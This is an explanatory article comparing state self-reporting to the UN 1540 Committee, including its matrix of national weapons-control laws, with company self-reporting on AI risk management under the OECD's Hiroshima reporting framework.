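# Self-reporting by states and companies to international bodies on AI risk management

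## What self-reporting to an international body means

In a self-report, a state or company describes its own conduct to an outside body. The constitution of the International Labour Organization, signed in 1919, required annual reports from member states, and later agreements on human rights, the environment, trade and weapons included similar provisions. In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) call self-reporting the most common form of "enforcement" (their quotation marks) in international law. They note that some 85 of 227 arms control agreements provide for nothing more intrusive than self-reporting.

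The main channel for self-reporting on AI is new and runs from companies to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum in Paris. A much older channel, from states to a committee of the UN Security Council, covers weapons of mass destruction, not AI, but it offers more than twenty years of experience in asking governments to describe how they control a dangerous technology.

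The 1540 Committee is named after the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The Committee consists of the Council's fifteen current members, supported by a Group of Experts. States send it national reports on the measures they have taken or plan to take, and the experts record their findings for each state in a standard table called the matrix. The Council asked for first reports by 28 October 2004. It set up the Committee for two years at most but has kept it going ever since. According to the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, 185 states and one regional organisation had sent a first report by 1 January 2023.

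The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. It is based on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code of 11 actions that the G7 group of industrial democracies produced in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries in the summer of 2024 (Italian G7 presidency, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD announced that 13 companies had pledged to complete it by then, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first round produced 25 reports, which the OECD publishes. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form meant to attract small firms and companies that deploy AI without building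 models. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026).

### How a self-report differs from other evidence

A body that receives a self-report relies on what the author chooses to write down, while inspectors can check for themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states self-report their stocks of chemical weapons, and staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit the sites to verify the declarations. A state may also request a "challenge inspection" of another's facilities. Creamer and Simmons observe that negotiators often add such verification when the stakes are high. The 1540 Committee also deals with chemical weapons but does not investigate anyone.

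Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper written for the OECD, defines peer review as the systematic examination and assessment of a state's performance by other states, with the ultimate goal of helping that state improve. The process often starts with a self-report, but the reporting government does not make the final assessment. At the World Trade Organization, for instance, the government under review and the organisation's staff both supply material on that government's trade policies, and other governments then question it in a public forum.

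*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the leading AI developers in which third parties use deep access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Such audits provide assurance, which means an outside party's examination of whether a reported statement is true. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can it rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so a reader who learns that a company's claims have been checked still needs to ask how.

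Companies also write other documents about themselves that are easy to mistake for OECD-style self-reports, such as incident notifications. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers tell governments and others about deaths and serious injuries, damage to critical infrastructure, cybersecurity incidents and near misses. A company sends such a notification in response to a specific event, but it fills in the Hiroshima questionnaire to describe its standing arrangements, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

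A system card sets out a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and a safety framework explains how a company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Both differ in another way, because a company can publish them without submitting them to any body. Unless a law or code prescribes the contents, the company chooses the topics as well as the answers. If it has to submit the document to an authority, the document is also a self-report. The categories can also overlap when a company links to its system card from its Hiroshima report, since the card then becomes supporting material for a self-report.

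### Filed, complete and true

When officials announce that a state or company "has reported", this means only that a document arrived. Listeners tend to infer more, but the document may be incomplete or untrue.

It is easy to check whether a state or company filed a report, but filing reveals little about conduct. States that report to the UN's human rights bodies are initially no better at respecting rights than states that do not, according to Creamer and Simmons. Their history of the subject also shows that a high response rate does not mean the reports get serious review. In 1956 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked member states for a human rights report every three years. Half of those asked (41 states) replied in the first round, and over 80 percent (67 states) replied in the second. The Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and from 1965 they went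 to a sub-commission that generally did not read them.

A report can be checked for completeness only against a fixed set of questions. The Hiroshima framework has one, and OECD staff confirm that every question has an answer, that every link opens, and that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". National reports to the 1540 Committee have no fixed set of questions, because the UN's *Guidelines for Reporting* leave both format and content to each state. If a national report doesn't mention a law, it is therefore hard to tell whether the state lacks that law or just left it out.

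A complete report can still be nearly useless. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, required companies to disclose every year whether they had obtained certain minerals from mines in the Congo that armed groups controlled. In the early reports, companies typically answered, perhaps truthfully, that they could not determine who controlled the mines.

The truth of a self-report is hard to check. An organisation that submits a Hiroshima report must attest that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. This attestation has some value, but nobody other than the organisation vouches for the information. Brundage and colleagues compare such arrangements to companies "checking their own homework" and point to the poor record of that approach in other industries. They also warn that even an auditor's conclusion can become misleading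 within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A questionnaire that companies complete once a year must be at least as likely to become misleading, since an answer that was true in April may be false by June even if nobody lied.

### Duties, requests and promises

A true and complete report may describe noncompliance, which is conduct that falls short of a binding duty or, under a voluntary code, of a commitment the reporter has made. What counts as noncompliance therefore depends on the reporter's duties and commitments, which are very different for states and companies.

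As worded, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but only asks them to report on what they have done. In the first three paragraphs, the Council decided that all states "shall" refuse support to non-state actors who seek these weapons, "shall" adopt and enforce laws against them, and "shall" establish controls over the relevant materials. In the fourth, it only "calls upon" states to report. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reads the "shall" paragraphs as legally binding and the rest as politically binding. Some commentators treat reporting as a duty too. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, for example, describes all member states as "obliged" to report. The Council could have made reporting a duty, as the 1965 convention against racial discrimination did for every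 state that joined.

A state with no law to stop a private group from making a biological weapon is in breach of the resolution's second paragraph, even if it sends the Committee a long, candid report admitting the gap. If another state has excellent, well-enforced laws but has never written to the Committee, it has not done what the Security Council requested, but it has not breached any of the first three paragraphs.

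A company might write in its Hiroshima report that outside experts test each of its models before release, then release a model that no outsider has tested. The Hiroshima Code is voluntary, so the company has breached no legal duty under it, though it may have breached other laws. But it has failed to do what it told the OECD it does. Under the rules for the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD may remove an organisation from its public list of participants if the organisation acted out of line with its submission, knowingly gave inaccurate information, or let more than a year pass without a new report. A competitor that never took up the code could release the same untested model without contradicting a report or risking removal from the list. Because the rule on conduct compares a company's actions with its own submission, a company that reports specifics gives others more to hold against it than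 one that writes in generalities.

The consequences are mild for both states and companies. Creamer and Simmons point out that domestic regulators who rely on self-reports can usually punish the violations they detect, whereas international bodies have very little power even over those who fail to report at all. These bodies depend on moral suasion and peer pressure.

### What self-reports are for

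If penalties are weak, the case for self-reporting must rest largely on the other benefits its supporters claim. The most modest is that those who report learn from each other. The OECD (2026) expects the Hiroshima framework to help spread good practices, and Kolt and colleagues argue that developers who share what they know about risks and safeguards can design better safeguards.

A report can also show who needs help. The Security Council recognised in 2004 that some states would lack the legal infrastructure, experience or money to carry out the resolution, and it invited others to assist them. A state may request assistance in its national report, and the Committee passes such requests on to governments and organisations that have offered support. A report serves this purpose only if it is candid about weaknesses, which companies do not seek to display under their logos on an OECD web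 page.

Trust is the benefit the OECD stresses most. At the launch in 2025, it promised "comparable information" on how companies manage risk, and with it more trust and accountability. That promise depends on how well readers can compare different reporters' answers to the same question. Brundage and colleagues doubt that openness alone can produce well-founded trust in the most advanced developers, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Their objection is strong, because readers who can see which company claims more must still decide whom to believe.

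Some of the value of self-reporting may arise before anyone outside reads the report, because an official who has to describe a country's controls must first find out what they are. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights set out seven objectives for state reports in its first General Comment. The Carnegie Council's *ESC Rights Assessments at the UN* (1997) lists a comprehensive review of national laws, rules and practices first among them. The committee also wanted reporting to open government policy to public scrutiny. Even a badly received requirement can lead to internal review. After the first uninformative reports on Congolese minerals, some companies began to trace their supplies, and auditors developed the capacity to certify sources as "conflict free".

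Finally, self-reports might expose breaches. The G7 spoke of monitoring when it commissioned the Hiroshima framework, and the Security Council told the 1540 Committee to report on how states implemented the resolution. Neither body has the staff or mandate to carry out inspections, and in both cases people disagree about how far self-reporting brings breaches to light anyway.

A reporting channel can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. World Trade Organization members set up their trade policy reviews to make policies transparent, and expressly not to enforce trade law. The best evidence that reporting changes behaviour comes from human rights, where states that take part in reporting more often later have less discrimination against women and fewer violations of physical integrity. But expert committees repeatedly question those governments about their reports, civil society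 groups submit their own "shadow reports", and local newspapers cover the proceedings. Creamer and Simmons think this surrounding activity produces much of the effect, though they do not causally test each mechanism. OECD staff do not question companies about the substance of their answers, so it would be rash to expect the same results from the Hiroshima framework.

Finding breaches can also conflict with finding out who needs help, because a government has less reason to admit a missing law to a body that might punish it. The 1540 Committee prioritizes help. The UN describes the Committee's relationship with states as cooperative and says it is not a sanctions committee, so a government can list the laws it lacks and ask for help drafting them without expecting the Committee to prosecute it.

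## How states report under Security Council resolution 1540

Governments report on the duties in the first three operative paragraphs of Resolution 1540. (Operative paragraphs are the numbered ones after the preamble, where the Council sets out its decisions.) The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace and allows the Council to bind every member state.

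Paragraph 1 bars governments from supporting non-state actors who try to make, obtain, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them. The Security Council defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity that acts without the lawful authority of any state, so the term can cover a company or a lone chemist as well as a terrorist group.

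Paragraph 2, on criminal law, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also forbid attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts, or taking part as an accomplice.

Paragraph 3 requires states to keep track of related materials, guard them, police their borders against smuggling and brokering, and control exports. The export controls must also cover transit, re-export, and the financing and transport of a shipment. "Related materials" include equipment and technology that someone could use to design or produce one of the weapons, but only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement, or a national control list, covers them.

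Paragraphs 2 and 3 repeatedly use the words "appropriate" and "effective", which the Council did not define. According to the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee*, a profile in a guide to UN counterterrorism bodies, each state decides what the words mean and the Committee sets no specific standards. For example, the resolution requires a law against helping a bioterrorist, but does not specify how long the prison sentence should be or how many inspectors a government should employ.

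### Binding duties and a request to report

These three paragraphs bind states, but paragraph 4 only "calls upon" them to report. In the same sentence, the Council uses the binding verb "decides" to establish the Committee, so the drafters chose a weaker verb for reporting. The Council also uses "calls upon" in paragraphs 8 to 10, where it encourages states to promote treaties and hold dialogue.

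UN officials have not always kept to this distinction. In an early briefing to the Security Council, the speaker said that all states "have to present" a first report. The 1540 Committee (2006) wrote that the resolution "requests" reports, which is closer to the text. The Committee's *Report to the Security Council by the Chairman* (2005) describes the legislative and administrative duties as "binding" and reporting as something the Council had "called upon" states to do. The UK government also described the duty to adopt legislation as binding when it submitted its action plan and fourth report.

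The Council's later resolutions also support reading the reporting provision as a request rather than a duty. In 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022 the Council repeated its call on states that had not yet reported to do so "without delay", according to the UN's reporting guidelines, but it did not make reporting mandatory.

### From free-form reports to the matrix

The Committee issued its first reporting guidelines in August 2004, about two months before the deadline. In them, it simply told states to follow the structure of the resolution. *United States report to the Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) reproduces the resolution's first paragraph and lists American policies beneath it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a report that is arranged the same way and refers to the Committee's guidelines.

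The reports differed despite their shared headings, because governments varied in their capacity to carry out the resolution and in how they went about it. Under the same heading, one government might cite section numbers and maximum sentences while another declared its firm opposition to terrorism. At first, the Committee had nobody to sort through the reports. Its first four experts signed their contracts in February and March 2005, by which time about a hundred reports had arrived, and four more joined that summer.

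The experts broke the resolution into questions, such as whether a state has a law against transporting chemical weapons and whether it punishes offenders. They gave each question its own field in a table called the matrix, which had 382 fields per state, according to the International Peace Institute. They filled in the fields from the first reports and added official information that governments had given to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

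The Committee then prepared letters to all 124 states that had reported by December 2005, asking them to clarify their answers or supply more information. It also decided to show each of these states its matrix. By mid-December, 42 governments had replied with an updated report, and most of them included an amended matrix. The matrix, originally the experts' working table, had become something close to the questionnaire that states had lacked in 2004. Governments may still write a narrative report, fill in the matrix template, or combine the two.

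The experts also prepared matrices for states that had not reported. In an early statement, the 1540 Committee planned to write again to these governments, enclosing a matrix and a database of their legislation to make a first report easier to prepare. Every member state now has a matrix, according to the Committee's web page *1540 Matrices*, so having one does not prove that a state has reported. A matrix is not a self-report, since the experts write it, but they draw on national reports and other official government information. A matrix therefore offers little protection against a government that misdescribes its own laws in all of these sources.

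The current procedure gives governments a large say over what their matrices contain and whether they are published. The Committee periodically updates each matrix and shares it with the state for comment. Once they agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it on its website. Consulting the state is useful because its civil servants know their own statutes far better than a handful of experts in New York can. But a government can also object to an unflattering entry, and refuse publication if its objection fails.

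Governments sometimes allow unflattering entries to be published. Bhutan's matrix, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved on 9 December 2020, is on the website with 11 of its 16 rows on border and export controls completely empty.

### The rows and columns of the template

Some states complained during the Committee's 2009 review that the matrix was too complex. The Committee approved revised templates in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce the number of fields. It posts the latest version on its *Current Matrix Template* page as a PDF and as a Word file that officials can type into. The matrices approved in December 2020 have eight parts and 79 rows.

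| Part | Paragraphs of the resolution | Rows | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, with parts of 5, 8 and 10 | 19 | Treaties joined, memberships, and a statement on not helping non-state actors |
| II | 2 | 12 | Laws against making, possessing, using, assisting, financing and so on |
| III | 3 (a) and (b) | 10 | Accounting for, securing and physically protecting weapons and materials |
| IV | 3 (a) and (b) | 10 | Nuclear only: regulator, licensing, agreements with the IAEA |
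| V | 3 (a) and (b) | 3 | Chemical only: national authority, licensing, old or abandoned weapons |
| VI | 3 (a) and (b) | 1 | Biological only: licensing and registration |
| VII | 3 (c) and (d), with 6 | 16 | Border checks, brokering, export licences, transit, financing of shipments |
| VIII | 7 and 8 (d) | 8 | Assistance offered or requested, work with industry and the public, contact points |

Parts II, III and VII have the most elaborate columns. The left block, headed "National legal framework", has one narrow column each for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and a wide column where the experts cite the relevant laws. The right block has the same layout and covers enforcement and penalties. A last column is for remarks. Each row therefore has six cells for a code, for a total of 228 across the three parts. The other five parts contain only text.

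The experts have four options for each cell. An "X" means the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps "and/or" has given specific references to a law or official practice as evidence of them. A question mark means the references may be incomplete or not directly relevant. "NA" means the state has declared in a legally binding instrument that it does not have the materials or facilities concerned. The experts leave a cell blank when they have too little information for an "X" or a question mark.

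The template is much better suited to recording laws than conduct, especially for paragraph 1, which bans governments from supporting non-state actors who seek these weapons. This is perhaps the gravest duty in the resolution, but only one row deals with it directly, and the experts use that row to record a statement by the state. Bhutan's entry records the country's strong opposition to any such support, but a government that was secretly supplying a terrorist group could make the same statement.

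### One entry, from the report to the cell

The British ban on helping someone develop a biological weapon shows how a sentence in a national report becomes a code in the matrix. The UK sent its first report in September 2004, and the Committee replied with a matrix on 18 July 2005. Two months later, UK officials answered with the *Second report of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2005) and attached their own amended matrix.

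That second report describes the law in some detail. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans the development of biological weapons, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, a general criminal statute, makes it an offence to help someone do what the 1974 Act forbids. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 covers people who help a foreigner commit the offence outside the UK.

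This information appears in Part II of the UK's matrix, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved on the same day as Bhutan's. Row 10 covers laws against assisting in any of the acts listed in the rows above it. The experts put an "X" in the biological column and cite the 1974, 2001 and 1861 Acts beside it. Officials named the same three statutes in 2005, though the experts may also have used the two later reports that the UK sent in 2007 and 2013.

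The enforcement block of the same row also has an "X" for biological weapons, and the experts cite the same three Acts beside it. They give no sentence for someone who assists, although they note life imprisonment in the row on manufacturing. They also mention no investigation or prosecution. The "X" rests on the statutes alone, although a reader might take the word "enforcement" in the heading to mean there is evidence that the police and courts apply the law.

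Row 11, on financing, shows that the experts do more than copy the UK's claims. The UK had argued that assistance, including money, "may amount to" aiding and abetting. The experts accepted this kind of argument for the legal framework and put an "X" under all three types of weapon. For enforcement, they put three question marks and cited only provisions on financial sanctions and related crimes under the Security Council's sanctions regimes, which is not quite the same as punishing someone who pays for a weapons laboratory.

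Factual details can also change between a state's report and the matrix. The UK wrote in 2005 that it had deposited its ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, but the date in the matrix is 27 November 1968. The treaty only opened for signature on 1 July, so the later date looks right, and someone evidently checked the date the UK had reported.

### What a filled cell establishes

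An "X" means that the experts found official evidence of a relevant measure and that the Committee's fifteen members accepted the entry. In most cases the matrix also cites the source, which is probably its most useful feature. For example, a reader can check that the UK bans assistance to bioweapons developers by reading the three Acts cited.

The Committee warns in every matrix that an "X" does not necessarily mean a state has met its obligations in full. Bhutan, like the United Kingdom, has an "X" in all six coded cells of the row on assistance. For the legal framework, the experts cite an article of Bhutan's constitution in conjunction with its procedure code, the laws by which Bhutan ratified the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and an international convention against terrorist bombings. For enforcement, they cite one article of the penal code. Bhutan's law may well work,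 but its provisions are much more general than the British statutes, and a reader who only counts codes would see no difference between the two countries.

Bhutan's entry has another problem. In Part I, where the experts record when a state joined a treaty, Bhutan's row for the convention against terrorist bombings is blank. Yet they cite the same convention as a legal basis in four rows of Part II. Perhaps Bhutan had joined and nobody filled in the date, or perhaps the experts relied on a treaty that did not bind the country. The other laws they cite might justify the "X" in either case.

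An "X" and the text around it can also be out of date. The UK's matrix of December 2020 lists the EU among the organisations the UK belongs to and the Euratom treaty among the regional instruments that bind it, although the UK had left both that January. These errors do little harm, but laws can also change between updates.

### What an empty cell establishes

A blank means only that the experts lacked information, so readers can conclude less from it than from an "X". It is as ambiguous as a gap in a national report.

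In Bhutan's row on possession, for example, the experts put an "X" for nuclear weapons in the enforcement block and cite an article of the penal code that punishes possession. The nuclear cell in the legal framework block is empty, so a reader who checked only that cell could wrongly conclude that Bhutan allows private citizens to own nuclear weapons.

In the row on transport, all six of Bhutan's coded cells are empty. The UK has an "X" in all six, even though British officials had explained in 2005 that their main weapons laws contain no specific transport offences. They argued that none was needed, because someone who drives a biological weapon around in a lorry already commits the offence of retaining it. The experts cited UK customs provisions and rules on dangerous goods in this row. Bhutan also bans the possession of biological weapons, so by the British argument its law would cover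 the lorry driver too. Its empty cells may reflect a real gap in the law, or only that no official had time to make that argument.

Drafting a report takes staff. A government with a large legal department can find an old statute for almost every row of the matrix, while one with a small department will leave cells blank. The number of blanks therefore partly reflects administrative capacity. It still helps the Committee with its main purpose, directing assistance, because a government that cannot describe its laws may need help as much as one that has none.

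### Why the matrix does not measure compliance

At the top of each published matrix, the Committee states that the matrices "are not a tool for measuring compliance" and that the entries are "only indicators of fact". It adds that they do not prejudice any discussion, in the Security Council or elsewhere, of a state's compliance. The Committee says it intends to use the matrices as a reference tool for technical assistance and for its dialogue with states.

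States had reasons to want such assurances from the start. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, call the resolution "legislative" and point out that states usually settle this area of law among themselves. Treaties bind the governments that join them, but here the Council's fifteen members told every country which laws to pass. The Council had done something similar in a 2001 resolution on terrorism, and according to the International Peace Institute, some governments objected to its taking on that role again. Several also worried about the burden on already stretched administrations.

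Others suspected that enforcement would follow. The Acronym Institute reports widespread concern that the resolution originated in a US wish to win support for the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept shipments of weapons and related goods. China, Russia and many other states said they did not accept the resolution as permission for interceptions that international law would otherwise forbid. They had some cause for caution, because the Council said in paragraph 11 that it would monitor implementation closely and take further decisions if necessary.

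A government with these worries could see a table of its missing laws, prepared for a Security Council committee, as a step toward accusing it. The disclaimer makes it easier for such a government to cooperate. It also helps keep states sending information, because a state that feared the matrix would send less and could withhold its consent to publication.

The disclaimer is diplomatic, but it also accurately reflects the matrix's limits as a measure of compliance. The Committee has no agreed standard for judging whether a law is "appropriate" or "effective". Because the definition of an "X" contains "and/or", two identical codes can stand for different things. The Committee also has little ability to monitor how states apply their laws, which has led critics to complain that the system encourages "paper compliance".

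### AI and the 2027 review

None of the 79 rows in the matrix template mentions AI, and neither does any entry in Bhutan's matrix. The UN does not ask about it in its reporting guidelines either. A state chooses the contents of its national report and could raise the subject there, but the experts would have no obvious place in the matrix to record what it wrote. The reports that shaped the matrix date from 2004 and 2005, long before governments began to worry that language models might help people make weapons.

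The row closest to AI is "intangible technology transfers" in Part VII, which covers knowledge and data sent electronically or passed on in person. It is empty for Bhutan. The UK told the Committee in 2005 about an order that controls the transfer "by any means" of technology that may be intended for a weapons programme outside the European Community. Such a rule could conceivably apply to someone who sends a specialised AI model abroad for such a programme. However, the model would count as related material under the resolution only if a treaty, arrangement or national control list covered it.

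The resolution covers weapons made with the help of AI even though the matrix has no row for AI. A person who uses a chatbot to help a terrorist group design a pathogen is assisting that group, and a ban on assistance does not need to name the tool. The matrix does not show whether a state requires AI developers to prevent such use, because the template has no question about it.

The Committee could add one in its next comprehensive review, which the Council has asked it to complete by December 2027. The Committee adopted a guide to how the review will run, called a modalities paper, in December 2025, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Committee's *What's New?* page lists the paper under 15 December. It is unclear whether the paper mentions AI.

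The preparations suggest that the evidence for the review will include little about AI, whatever the modalities paper contains. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) said that in 2026 the Committee and its experts would begin updating the information on individual states that forms the basis of the review, and encouraged governments to send material as soon as possible. The Committee organises that information in the matrices. Unless it changes the matrix template or asks governments a separate question, it will have no systematic record of what they do about AI, even if Council members raise the subject in debate.

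Export controls may be an easier way to bring AI under resolution 1540. In a briefing to the Council on 16 March 2026, the United States reported that the 1540 Committee had published its first voluntary technical reference guide, on national export controls. *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the guide as a key milestone. The resolution's definition of related materials includes whatever states put on their control lists, so a government can bring a dangerous AI model under its 1540 controls by adding it to its own list, without waiting for the Committee to revise the matrix.

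## How companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The 1540 Committee at first let states choose the form and content of their reports, and its experts then had to work out what the reports had in common. The OECD gave companies a fixed list of questions from the start. Because its staff do not judge the answers, a reader can learn little from a report beyond what the company discloses in response to those questions.

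### From the Code to a questionnaire

The questions come from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its 11 actions call on an organisation to:

1. identify, evaluate and mitigate risks while developing and deploying AI systems;
2. deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment;
3. publish its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
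4. share information and report incidents to others, including governments;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. secure its systems against outside intruders and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
9. prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change and poor health;
10. help develop international technical standards and use them;
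11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

Few of the actions in the G7 code of conduct set a minimum that an organisation could clearly fail to meet. For example, the G7 "encouraged" organisations to take "appropriate measures" under Action 11, and asked for watermarks only "where technically feasible" under Action 7.

The G7 was more specific about what could go wrong. Under Action 1 it named seven groups of risk:

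- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harm to health and safety, for instance through interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination;
- threats to democratic values and human rights;
- events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or sector.

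Organisations "commit to devote attention" to these risks, though only "as appropriate".

The G7 also promised in the Code to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers said they looked forward to OECD-supported mechanisms for monitoring organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code.

The OECD tested its draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and none of the organisations came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities, research institutes and consultancies that advise on AI compliance, so some of them would not later have to fill in the form about an AI model of their own.

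The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), went through the Code action by action and reprinted the relevant text above the questions. It split Action 1 into three sections and repeated the full text above each. Participants had to complete the survey in one session.

Participants in the pilot complained mostly about repetition and vagueness, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Fourteen organisations wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, with word limits and examples, and nine wanted explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Four worried about having to disclose confidential information. The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential to encourage candour, but told participants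 it expected to make later reports public.

### The 39 questions of version 1

For the version that opened in February 2025, the OECD dropped the action-by-action order and grouped its questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation;
- risk management and information security;
- transparency reporting;
- governance and incident management;
- content authentication;
- research and investment;
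- "advancing human and global interests".

This removed much of the repetition but made it harder to see whether an organisation follows a particular action. The governance theme alone draws on five of the 11 actions.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 lettered questions. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, takes a simple yes or no. The rest have an open text box, and the Word version has no word limits.

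Some questions, such as "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?", prompt companies to describe a process. A company might answer that its testers log each problem, a committee rates the problems by severity, and engineers fix the worst before release. The reader learns the intended order of events, but not whether a test has ever delayed a release. The wording also presupposes that tests lead to action.

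Other questions can be answered with a specific fact. When asked "How often are security measures reviewed?", one company might answer "every quarter" and another "once a year", and a reader can compare the two. Even these answers are only roughly comparable, because the OECD does not define a review, and one company's quarterly review may be less thorough than another's annual one.

A few questions leave room for an unflattering answer. For example, the OECD asks, "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" The words "if at all" allow a company to admit that it tests its models in less protected conditions, but the admission would appear on a public website.

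The OECD dealt with some of the repetition by combining several questions in one answer box. Question 1e covers the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk, who can use its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether it rewards people who disclose problems. A company can fill the box by writing only about its metrics. The OECD's published rules do not specify whether the completeness check counts each part of such a question separately.

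In question 1a, the OECD asks each organisation how it defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The OECD does not define "unreasonable risks" itself, although nine pilot participants wanted definitions. There is a case for leaving the definition to each organisation, since a hospital software firm and the developer of a general chatbot face different dangers. But two companies can then both report that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and mean different things by it.

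### Filing, listing and delisting

The OECD accepts reports from organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The Global Partnership is an intergovernmental initiative that has combined with the OECD's own AI work. Eligibility does not depend on an organisation's safety record.

Staff can draft the answers in a Word document, but the organisation has to submit them through an online form. At the end of version 1, the organisation ticks a box to attest that its answers are accurate. OECD staff then check that the report is complete and publish it. The first round had a deadline of 15 April 2025, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech reported at the launch. Organisations can now file at any time.

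The OECD may ask for "complementary submissions" between yearly reports, which could be useful if a company released a very different model a month after filing. Its filing instructions make organisations responsible for information that is "accurate and up to date", which could mean that a company should correct its report when its practices change. However, the rules require no updates beyond the yearly renewal.

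The OECD promises to publish every submission in full, so it tells organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data. This particularly limits what they can say about security. Question 2g, for example, covers how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A very detailed answer would help someone steal the weights and copy the model.

The OECD can also request supporting information that it will not publish. In principle, a company could back up a claim this way with an internal test report. But OECD staff do not verify the substance of what companies submit, and the OECD does not explain what they would do with the test report.

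In return for filing a report, an organisation that commits to the Code is listed under the "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process), where the OECD displays its name, logo and report. The idea comes from the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, which proposed a brand to identify participants. The OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices or AI systems nor a certification that it complies with the Code; however, a customer who sees the logo on an OECD page could easily assume it is both.

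The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if its report has lapsed, if its conduct does not match the report or it knowingly gave inaccurate information, if it turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, or if it does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission.

Staff can check eligibility from a company's address and lateness from the date of its report. Establishing that a company acted inconsistently with its report requires knowing what it did, and establishing that it knowingly made a false statement requires knowing what it believed. The OECD's rules do not name a person or body to investigate either question, set a standard of proof or give the company a right of reply. Under the rules, the OECD "may" delist an organisation but does not have to.

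A company that refuses to provide non-public supporting information seems not to risk delisting, because the grounds for delisting mention only complementary submissions. The OECD could perhaps treat the two as the same, but it has not said so in writing.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven themes of version 1 and cuts the numbered questions from 39 to 31. It isn't really shorter, because all but two of those questions have lettered follow-ups. There are 43 follow-ups in total, though a company can skip some of them depending on its earlier answers.

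An organisation now begins by selecting one or more roles. Model developers design, build and train AI models. Application developers build products or services around a model, and deployers put those products to use. Everyone fills in the same form, but the OECD marks which roles it recommends should answer each question. It recommends that model developers and application developers each answer 30 of the 31 questions, and that deployers answer 22. For example, the OECD does not expect a deployer to explain where a model's training data came from or how the deployer protects copyright.

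The labels do not always fit the questions. Question 26 is for application developers and deployers, but it concerns how users know they are dealing with an AI system "developed by your organization". A shop that uses another firm's chatbot on its website would have to guess what to report.

Tick boxes are the biggest change. On governance, for example, an organisation ticks the bodies that oversee AI risk, such as the board of directors, senior management or an independent advisory body. It then describes in its own words who makes decisions and who is ultimately accountable. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) points out that this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

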